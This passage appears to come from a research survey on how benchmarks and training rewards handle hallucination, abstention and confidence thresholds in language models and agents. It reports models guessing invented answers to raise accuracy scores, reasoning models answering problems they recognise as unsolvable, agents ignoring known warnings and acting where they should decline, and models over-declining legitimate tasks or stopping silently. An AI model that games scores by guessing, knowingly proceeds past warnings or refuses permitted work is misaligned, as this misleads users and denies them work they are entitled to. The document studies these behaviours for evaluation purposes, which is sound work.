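Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations persist because most tests reward guessing. In a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know". WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. But "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points there because it does not help the user, while a fair answer with some invented facts earns 5 or 6.

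They argue that developers use such scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. A change that removes many errors but lowers accuracy appears to make the model worse, so developers end up favoring models that guess. They think adding a separate hallucination test would do little because the many accuracy tests would outweigh it.

The survey is good evidence of how the benchmarks score replies, but the claim that this scoring influences developers' choices rests on argument rather than measurement. The survey also covers only the most prominent tests, as they stood in June 2025. HELM, one of the collections surveyed, contains hundreds of other tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the correct answer.

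The paper also gives a reason why models will keep being asked questions they should decline. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a well-calibrated model has an error rate after pretraining at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. Later training can replace these errors with abstentions, but an accuracy score gives developers no reason to do so.

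### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA tests models on obscure facts, such as the years a particular politician was vice president, and each reply is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, presents it as a check on whether models "know what they know". According to Kalai and colleagues, accuracy is still often the headline figure.

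Two OpenAI models received the questions first without a rubric, then with one that gave no credit for abstaining and asked for a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

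When given only the questions, o4-mini gave 4.6 more right answers and 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-5-mini, so the break-even penalty between them is only about 0.08. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini led on accuracy too, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. So o4-mini had ranked higher for accuracy only because it guessed more.

GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it had to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right, a success rate of 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it answered when it could abstain. Although its tendency to abstain was a policy, it drew on information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

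OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports earlier results for the same pair, in which GPT-5-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The models rank in the same order in both runs, but GPT-5-mini declined 52% of the questions in the earlier run and 63% in the later one. The share of questions a model declines can evidently vary by about ten points between two runs of the same test.

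### Four models with and without a rubric

Kalai and colleagues also gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of early 2026, first alone and then with rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The rubrics stated each penalty as a credit for abstaining, such as 75% for a penalty of 3. The table gives the results for penalties of 0 (accuracy) and 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Score at L = 1, no rubric | Accuracy, rubric stated | Score at L = 1, rubric stated |
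|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Without a rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked last on accuracy but second when each wrong answer lost a point (L = 1). Its two scores imply that it declined about a third of the questions, compared with about 7% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4. With a best-guess rubric, Claude's accuracy rose by 9 points, and its gap with Grok 4 shrank from 12 points to 3. With a rubric that set a penalty of 1, all four models scored better than they had without a rubric, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 improved much more than Claude, which fell to last place.

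This suggests that Claude came second because it declined more readily, not because it was better at recognising its own errors. Once the other models had a reason to decline, they overtook it. The rank correlation between accuracy and the score at L = 1 was about 0.3 without a rubric and 0.8 with one.

With four models, though, a couple of swaps in rank account for the whole change, and Claude's lead over GPT-5 without a rubric, 0.07 to 0.05, could be due to chance. Kalai and colleagues write that this is "not a controlled evaluation across models". They used default settings, did no tuning and did not adjust for how much each model cost to run.

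The experiment tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a fix for hallucination. The fix was a consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Without a rubric, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 49% to 42%. For all four models, accuracy fell and the score at L = 1 rose, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check each time.

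With the rubric stated, the check improved scores at every penalty, including accuracy. At a penalty of 0, however, Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain in accuracy does not show that a model can abstain without lowering its accuracy.

The check also removed the disagreement between the rankings. With the check and no rubric, all four models abstained largely by the same rule, and their order was the same on accuracy as in the penalty ranking at L = 1: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

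### How well models follow a stated penalty

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the rubric stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

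*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that stating a penalty had even less effect. It tested 11 leading models on school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, with stated penalties from 1 to 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 25, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong scores an average of −1.6 per question. One possible reason the effect was smaller than on SimpleQA is that a model may detect a gap in its knowledge of obscure facts more easily than an error in its reasoning.

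Models can also be too cautious for the stated stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues when the instructions set a confidence threshold of only 10%.

Moon's own experiments used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, abstention barely changed when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, falling by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the threshold. When they had to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so they must have abstained on many questions they would have answered correctly.

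Moon then tested whether the models could apply a threshold without needing self-knowledge. The prompt showed a model one of its own answers, stated the probability that this answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the rubric. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.04. So a low score with an open rubric does not prove that a model lacks information about its errors, because the model may just fail to compare its probability of being correct with the threshold.

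These models are far smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, and they behave differently. Moon also ran the final versions of the small models on questions from SimpleQA Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Google made this version of the test by removing very similar questions, balancing the topics and improving the answer key. The small models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, as the larger models did, but unlike the larger models, none of them abstained detectably more at the higher penalty.

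An open rubric therefore removes some of the effect of a model's default policy from the ranking, but makes the ranking depend also on how well the model follows a numerical instruction. This seems worthwhile for leading models on SimpleQA, but the ranking of small models may mostly reflect how each one reacts to the phrasing.

### Objections to open rubrics

Users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A test with no rubric is closer to ordinary use, and it could also measure whether a model can assess how serious an error would be without being told. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the SimpleQA questions unprompted, which matters to anyone who plans to use a model without mentioning a penalty.

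They reply that without a stated penalty nobody can say what the model should have done, because inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. A single hidden penalty, like the one in AA-Omniscience, favours models whose usual caution happens to match it. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess in an exam and decline elsewhere, as people do. Both points are sound, because a test with no rubric measures a model's default policy, while an open rubric measures how well the model can adjust that policy.

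Another objection is that the three grades don't include one for hedged answers. "I would guess 1912" gives the user more information than either "1912" or "I don't know", but the grader has to count it as an answer or an abstention. A model that hedged only when in doubt could rank below one that abstained in those cases, although many users would prefer the hedges. Kalai and colleagues concede this, describe the three-way scheme as deliberately simple, and would like tests to cover hedging as well.

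### Changing the reward in training

Training experiments can start from a single model and change only the reward, so any difference in ranking must come from the training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with two small open models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to each question and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The accuracy reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

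If a model gives two replies to a hard question, one wrong and one an abstention, the accuracy reward scores both −1, so training favours neither. Only a correct answer can earn 1, so the model soon stops abstaining. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores higher than the wrong answer, so training makes abstaining more likely.

The table gives right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions, averaged over four question-answering tests. In the last two rows, the prompt included documents found by a search.

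| Model | Before training: right / wrong | Accuracy reward: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

In every row, the accuracy reward produced the more accurate model and the three-way reward produced the one with the better penalty score at L = 1. The break-even penalty for the two models ranges from 0.13 to 0.29. Compared with the model before training, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by 32 to 49 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by 4 points in the first row and by about 1 point in each of the next two, and raised it by almost 7 in the last.

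The extra abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. Without documents, the Llama model trained for accuracy answered every question. The one trained with the three-way reward declined about 48% of them, and gave 43 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions but only 6 fewer right ones. Wrong answers therefore made up about 88% of the reduction, compared with the 63% expected if the model had abstained at random.

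A refinement of this reward has made little further difference. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raised the relative reward for abstaining on questions where most of the model's other attempts were wrong. In a single training run, average accuracy stayed about the same (72.6% compared with 72.7%), and abstention improved on only 17 of 31 data sets.

Mohamadi and colleagues instead varied the penalty for wrong answers, training versions of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics problems with penalties from 0 to 10. With no penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut errors to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about one point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and its accuracy fell to about 63%. The version trained with a penalty of 10 would outrank the one trained with a penalty of 1 only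 on a test whose penalty was above about 7.

A developer can therefore make one model much more or less cautious, and its place in each ranking will change. Training a single model to adjust its caution on request has proved harder. When Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty in the prompt and trained one model on all the penalty values, it responded only weakly and did not match the separately trained versions. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on stated thresholds and found that it did not consistently follow thresholds it had not been trained on.

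### Changing separation in training

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for abstaining does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Luo and colleagues tried to improve separation directly. They had their model state its confidence with every answer and based the reward on AURC. The higher an answer's confidence ranked, the more reward the model gained if the answer was right and lost if it was wrong.

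They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. AURC was 0.44 with their reward, 0.56 with a reward for accuracy alone, and 0.51 with a reward for accuracy and calibration. Accuracy at full coverage was typically about the same or slightly lower with their reward, so almost all of the gain came from ranking the answers better. The version trained for accuracy and calibration had by far the lowest calibration error, 0.05 compared with 0.24 for theirs, but a worse AURC than theirs.

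Luo and colleagues also looked only at questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, which removes any difference in accuracy. Average confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones with the AURC reward, compared with 1.00 and 0.98 with the accuracy reward. Since the version trained for accuracy gave nearly every answer close to full confidence, some of the improvement may come from fixing a useless score, as with the image classifiers. But the AURC reward also gave the best or equal best AURC with every other confidence score they tried, so it probably changed more than the model's stated confidence.

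A third experiment suggests that some models already have the information they need to abstain but fail to act on it. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, studied questions that are unanswerable because a necessary fact is missing. Qwen3-4B often noted the gap in its written reasoning, but more than two times in five it then answered by making up an assumption. Li and Gu trained it for only ten steps on one such question, about the cost of a phone call with the initial rate left out. The teacher was a copy of the same model instructed to abstain on unanswerable questions, and the training used no correct answers.

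After training on one arithmetic problem that lacked a necessary rate, the model abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47.0%, with increases on history and science questions too. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The gain in abstention disappeared when the training problem included the rate. One arithmetic problem cannot have taught the model much about history, so the training must mainly have changed its policy on when to answer. This may not carry over to tests like SimpleQA, because a model can tell from the question that a fact is missing, but nothing in the question shows that it has misremembered the answer.

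Accuracy and selective answering can therefore change separately, at least in models of this size. The accuracy reward raised accuracy but worsened selective answering, while the AURC reward improved the separation of correct from incorrect answers and left accuracy nearly unchanged. The size of any real trade-off is harder to judge, because a declined question counts as not correct. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by 4 points under the three-way reward, but the model may have lost knowledge or may only have declined questions it could still answer. Asking the trained model to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would help distinguish these explanations.

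## Robustness tests: shifted, adversarial and unanswerable questions

The comparisons so far mostly rank models on one fixed set of questions. Users may also ask questions from a field or language that the developer did not tune for, misleading questions, and questions that have no answer. These questions can lower a model's accuracy, make its confidence scores worse at picking out errors, or make abstention the only right reply.

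### Familiar and unfamiliar questions in one test

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained the early model BERT-base on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers must be picked out of Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on sets of 8,000 questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, such as questions about news articles. Using the probability of its answer as the confidence score, the model could answer only 48% of the questions while keeping its selective risk within 20%. It could have answered 75% if the scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

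The problem was that the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. Equal overconfidence on every question would not have changed how its answers ranked by confidence, but the amount varied. For example, a model might assign 80% confidence to its answers on familiar questions and get 90% of them right, but assign 85% confidence to its answers on unfamiliar ones and get only half right. Any confidence threshold that keeps the familiar answers also keeps the unfamiliar ones.

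To correct the order, Kamath and colleagues trained a small separate classifier to predict whether each answer was right, using passage length, answer length and the question-answering model's five highest probabilities. Half of the classifier's training examples came from SQuAD and half from an unfamiliar collection, which was always different from the one used in the test. For comparison, they also trained the question-answering model itself on the unfamiliar collection.

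| Training of the model | Confidence score | Accuracy | Coverage at 20% risk | Coverage at 10% risk | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer probability | 59.9% | 48.2% | 21.1% | 0.205 |
| SQuAD | Separate classifier | 59.9% | 56.1% | 29.4% | 0.185 |
| SQuAD and extra collection | Answer probability | 61.4% | 51.8% | 22.8% | 0.196 |
| SQuAD | Perfect ranking | 59.9% | 74.9% | 66.6% | 0.096 |

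The accuracies can be calculated from the best possible coverages, since a perfect ranking at 20% risk keeps every right answer and adds one wrong answer for every four right ones. The model with the extra training was 1.5 points more accurate, but it ranked below the less accurate model with the separate classifier on all three selective measures. A developer who chose between the two systems by accuracy would therefore have picked the worse one for selective answering. The reversal is only weak evidence of which model has more information about its own errors, because the more accurate one kept its original confidence score.

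The classifier removed only about a fifth of the excess AURC. When trained on SQuAD alone, it already reached 53.7% coverage at 20% risk, so most of its gain came from being a better confidence score in general rather than from having seen unfamiliar questions. Corrupting photographs did no extra damage of this kind in Cattelan and Silva's tests, perhaps because every photograph in a test had the same level of corruption, so no test combined an easy half with a hard half whose answers could be accepted in place of the easy ones.

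### Adversarial questions and the weight of hard ones

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) tests BERT-base on 17 data sets, including adversarial ones, whose questions are designed to mislead a model. The data sets cover reading comprehension, spotting duplicate questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The adversarial sets exploit shortcuts that models tend to learn, for example with pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning.

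Varshney and colleagues compared the model's highest probability with more elaborate confidence scores, and none was consistently and considerably better. Averaging predictions made with random parts of the network switched off improved AURC by 0.28 points on a 100-point scale for familiar sentence pairs, and by even less on shifted questions. On adversarial duplicate questions, it made AURC 1.76 points worse. The researchers attribute this to individual predictions so inaccurate that combining them worsened the confidence estimate.

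These results all come from the same model, so they cannot show whether two models would swap ranks. They do complicate choosing the best confidence score for each model before ranking the models, because a score chosen on familiar questions may do worse than the plain probability on adversarial ones.

Accuracy rankings can also change when questions are weighted by difficulty. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, found that this weighting changed the order of ten models and lowered their scores overall. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Model G gets 78 of the easy ones and 6 of the hard ones right, and model H gets 70 and 12. G leads by 84% to 82% when all questions count equally, but H leads by 76% to 69% if each hard question counts three times.

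The mix of easy and hard questions can therefore make accuracy and selective answering rank models differently. On the weighted test, H has the higher accuracy, but if both models answer only the easy questions, G gets 2.5% of them wrong and H gets 12.5% wrong. Since both would abstain on the same questions, G's lower error rate would come from its higher accuracy on the easy questions, not from being better at choosing when to abstain.

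### One confidence threshold in 51 languages

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found a large effect of language in three current commercial services that choose among fixed options and return a probability for each. They sent each service 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages, from the MASSIVE collection, and asked which of 59 things the user wanted. The system acted on an answer when its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed the request to a person.

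OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, for example, correctly interpreted "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese. Its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply. Across all requests, its confidence cleared the threshold on 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The selective risk, or the share of answers clearing the threshold that were wrong, was at most 8.2% for any service in any language.

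A single threshold may suit one language better than another, so Yao and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each language and service. They chose each threshold on half of the requests to give a selective risk of 5%, and measured coverage on the other half.

| Service | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, other languages | Coverage at 5% risk, English | Coverage at 5% risk, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
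| gpt-6-luna | 78% | 74% | 57.8% | 40.5% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 88% | 80% | 81.1% | 63.1% |
| Perplexity Decider | 88% | 82% | 86.7% | 67.8% |

English still led the average of the other 50 languages by 17 to 19 points. In an earlier test, gpt-6-luna reached 80% coverage in English at 5% risk, 14 points above the average language. The larger study is the better guide, because the earlier test had only 150 requests per language and its thresholds were set on the same requests used to evaluate them. In the larger study, the same model's English coverage was more than 20 points lower.

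Accuracy explains part of the gap. If every service ranked its answers perfectly, the differences in accuracy alone would give English a coverage lead of 4 to 8 points at 5% risk. The remaining 10 points or so are not all due to worse separation of right answers from wrong ones, because real rankings are imperfect and lower accuracy reduces coverage more when errors are mixed in among the right answers. But when Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage at the 0.9 threshold as if each service were right 75% of the time in every language, English still led by 7 to 9 points, which suggests that worse separation also contributes.

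Coverage for gpt-6-luna was up to 32 points lower in other languages than in English, but its calibration error was within 1.8 points of the English figure in every language. Calibration error would not have revealed the drop in coverage, because a model can be well calibrated in two languages and still reach high confidence much less often in one of them.

The three services rank in the same order on both measures in the table, except that Microsoft's and Perplexity's are indistinguishable on accuracy in English. Those two services differ by almost 6 points in coverage at 5% risk.

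Accuracy in English is a poorer guide to either ranking in some other languages. Microsoft-Decision-1 was more accurate than gpt-6-luna in 47 of the 51 languages, including English, where it led by 10 points. In Burmese, however, gpt-6-luna was right on 74% of requests and Microsoft-Decision-1 on 58%. gpt-6-luna also cleared the 0.9 threshold on more requests, 50% compared with 33%. The same reversal occurred in Tamil. In both languages, the service that could handle more requests was the one that was more accurate in that language, not the one that was more accurate in English.

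These were translations of English originals, which may have favoured English. But Yao and colleagues found a larger gap with requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages. Among requests that a service interpreted correctly in both versions, the English translation cleared the threshold 25 to 33 points more often than the original.

Translating the MASSIVE requests into English before sending them cut the corresponding gap at the 0.9 threshold from about 10 points to about 1. With thresholds set for 5% risk, English still led by 7 to 14 points after translation. So an operator can recover some of the lost coverage without changing the model, though for gpt-6-luna the improvement at 5% risk was too small to distinguish from chance.

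A confidence threshold can also let through too many wrong answers, whereas on the voice-assistant requests it sent too many right answers to a person. On 300 pairs of sentences per language, gpt-6-luna had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. At the 0.9 threshold, it was wrong on 11% of the English pairs it answered and 29% of the Urdu ones. An operator could not fix both problems with one adjustment, and setting separate thresholds requires labelled examples in each language. Yao and colleagues chose thresholds for 5% risk using only 83 voice-assistant examples per language, and the risk on new requests exceeded 5% in 17 of 51 languages.

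### Questions that nobody can answer

Kamath and colleagues distinguish unanswerable questions, where a model should abstain because no system or person could infer the answer, from selective answering, where it should abstain when its own answer would be wrong. Nobody can yet say who won the 2030 World Cup, for example, but a model that declines to name an obscure politician's birthplace may lack a fact that another model has.

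Tests of unanswerable questions count how often a model abstains. They cannot use accuracy, because the questions have no right answers, or AUROC, which needs right answers to compare with wrong ones. They also test a different skill, such as noticing that "How many eggs do tigers lay?" assumes something false. A model could lack this skill even if its confidence scores for ordinary facts were excellent.

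*AbstentionBench* tested 20 leading models of early 2025 on 20 data sets. The questions had unknown or subjective answers, missing details, false premises, or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without it. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the focus of that training.

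This suggests that training can improve problem-solving while making this kind of abstention worse. The size of the effect is much less certain than one would expect from the number of models because, as Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, the 24% is an average over only two pairs of models. All the models are also well behind those now in use.

Reasoning models may detect that a problem has no solution and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it isn't. Li and Gu's experiment with a single training problem suggests the same. If so, an evaluator who sees a model answer an impossible question cannot conclude that the model failed to recognise that it was impossible.

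Access to a search engine can also make the two abilities diverge. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half answerable and half unanswerable, with the two halves matched for length and subject. One unanswerable question was "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Its answerable partner specified the country.

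With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The models probably found pages that looked relevant and based their answers on them. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search more often, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while its abstention rate kept falling.

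Across the models in their published results, accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones have a rank correlation of about −0.79 without search, so the more accurate models tended to abstain less. With search, the correlation is about +0.40.

Neither correlation deserves much weight. Without search, eight of the nine models abstained on between 50% and 54% of the 594 unanswerable questions. The standard error of each rate is about 2 points, so the order of these eight models is largely chance. Both correlations also depend heavily on one small model, Hermes3-3B. It was the least accurate model in both conditions, but its abstention rate fell from 61%, the highest, to 28%, the lowest, when it could search. Leaving it out changes the correlations to −0.70 and +0.14. Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention on these questions, but these data do not establish whether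 there is a weak link in either direction.

Hermes3-3B also illustrates a weakness of counting only abstentions on unanswerable questions. A model that knows very little may score well by declining many questions of every kind, as with the tiny models that had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. To rule this out, a test must also count how often the model declines questions it should have answered.

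### Agents that should sometimes stop

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mistake for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one task and to decline or ask for clarification in the other. In one pair, the user asks for a check that a policy document is the approved 2024 version, then for a briefing based on it. In the task that the agent should decline, the official register lists the approved version as 2025.

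An agent passes a pair of tasks only if it acts in the task that calls for it and declines the other. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. A program checks whether the agent took the crucial action, and a language model judges whether its final message amounts to declining.

The 17 models averaged 80.6% on tasks where they should act and 59.1% on tasks they should decline. The table shows eight of the models. Discrimination measures how well a model tells the two kinds of task apart, with 0 meaning not at all. The last column measures how strongly it leans towards acting, with 0 meaning no lean.

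| Model | Should act | Should decline | Both in a pair | Discrimination | Lean towards acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 1.27 | 0.49 |
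| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% | 1.39 | 0.04 |

Across all 17 models, the score for acting has a rank correlation of about −0.38 with the score for declining and 0.12 with the paired score. With so few models, a correlation weaker than about 0.48 in either direction could easily be due to chance.

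Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, but their score for acting is a poor measure of the ability to solve tasks. An agent passes when it takes the required action, even if it does the rest of the task badly. Models that are more willing to act therefore score higher on acting and lower on declining, which would produce a negative correlation between the two scores even if all the models were equally capable.

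The discrimination measure corrects for a general reluctance to act by comparing how often a model declines when it should with how often it declines when it shouldn't. Its rank correlation with the score for acting is about 0.45, which is positive but compatible with chance. Under the usual assumption that both kinds of task produce bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the measure's range from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.76 to 0.93. These are not comparable with the AUROCs in earlier sections, because they measure how well a model separates tasks it should do from tasks it should leave alone, rather than its right answers from its wrong ones.

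Separating discrimination from lean also explains some differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost 5 points higher than V3.2 on acting and 9 points lower on declining because it acted more readily, while its discrimination was practically the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored nearly the same on acting, but Pro declined correctly far more often because it was better at telling the tasks apart.

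### The tie between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have practically the same paired score. Of the pairs where both models gave a usable response, Gemini alone passed 35 and Opus alone passed 36. But Gemini was better at acting and Opus at declining, so the choice between them depends on how often a user's tasks contain a problem and how much harm a wrong action does.

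If the agent should decline one task in ten, then over 1,000 tasks Opus would fail to act on about 126 more legitimate tasks than Gemini, and Gemini would fail to decline about 14 more problematic tasks than Opus. Opus is the better choice only if a failure to decline does at least nine times as much harm as a failure to act.

Even this calculation is too favourable to Opus. Liu and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent takes no harmful action but stops without telling the user why. This happened in 17% of Gemini's runs on the tasks it should decline and 7% of Opus's. Counting these silent stops as failures is reasonable, because they give the user nothing to act on. But if they count as successes, Gemini's score for declining rises to 82.6% and Opus's to 86.1%. Opus would then be the better choice only if a failure to decline were more than 30 times as bad.

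The software that connects a model to its tools also affects its score. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus from Anthropic's software to OpenClaw, an open alternative, its score for declining rose from 79% to 92% and its score for acting fell from 76% to 70%. Kimi K2.5, an open model that had the lowest score for acting, rose from 64% to 81% when they moved it from OpenClaw to OpenAI's software. The choice of tasks alone gives paired scores a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the middle of the ranking is not reliable.

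Some agents may recognise a problem and go ahead anyway. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures occurred after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Liu and colleagues infer that agents mostly ignore warnings they are aware of. This is plausible, and some agents did mention a restriction before ignoring it. But a model may not register the importance of information a tool returns, so at most 74% of the failures in these tasks involved an agent knowingly going ahead.

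### Reliability beyond a single attempt

Researchers have started to report how reliable agents are separately from how many tasks they complete. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring four properties: consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and the severity of harm from failures. Predictability is the closest to selective answering because it concerns whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. The paper argues that greater capability does not automatically improve any of these properties, so each needs its own test.

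*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the order of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties, the judge and the running time. An agent that seems better overall may only suit the tasks in the test. Evaluators can check for this by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from agents, from tasks and from particular pairings of agent and task.

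Consistency can distinguish between models whose accuracy scores have become nearly identical. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, asks easy questions many times. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top 12 models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when one right attempt was enough. When every attempt had to be right, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4%.

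This exam does not let models abstain, but its results are relevant to using agreement between repeated answers as a confidence score. The top models answered nearly every question correctly at least once, so almost all of their failures involve a mix of right and wrong answers. Agreement might therefore work well on easy questions.

### Poor confidence or a different skill

These tests would be easier to interpret if all abstention came from one ability. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found some overlap between types of abstention in the small model Qwen3-4B. They compared its internal activity on pairs of questions that differed in one phrase. For example, asking when "the film *Casino Royale*" came out is ambiguous unless the question specifies "the 2006 film". Other pairs replaced a real novel with an invented one, or a harmless request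 with a harmful one. For each type, they identified a pattern of activity associated with abstaining. Strengthening the pattern for one type could also increase abstention on the others.

But strengthening these patterns also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered. The types may therefore share a general readiness to decline, rather than an ability to recognise when declining is right. The study also provides little evidence about facts that one model knows and another doesn't, because it represented missing knowledge with questions about invented things, which nobody could answer.

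The gaps that Kamath and colleagues and Yao and colleagues found come mostly from confidence scores failing under distribution shift, and partly from lower accuracy. The questions were answerable, and the models often answered them correctly, but the confidence scores either ranked those answers too low or fell below a threshold that had worked on other data. Using a better confidence score, setting a new threshold or translating the question recovered part of the loss.

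The unanswerable questions and the agent tasks instead test whether a model detects a flaw in a question or a reason to stop, and then acts on it. A model can do badly at this even if its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well. A low score on *AbstentionBench* or AgentAbstain is therefore not evidence that the model would rank badly at selective answering on answerable questions.

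## What to report alongside accuracy

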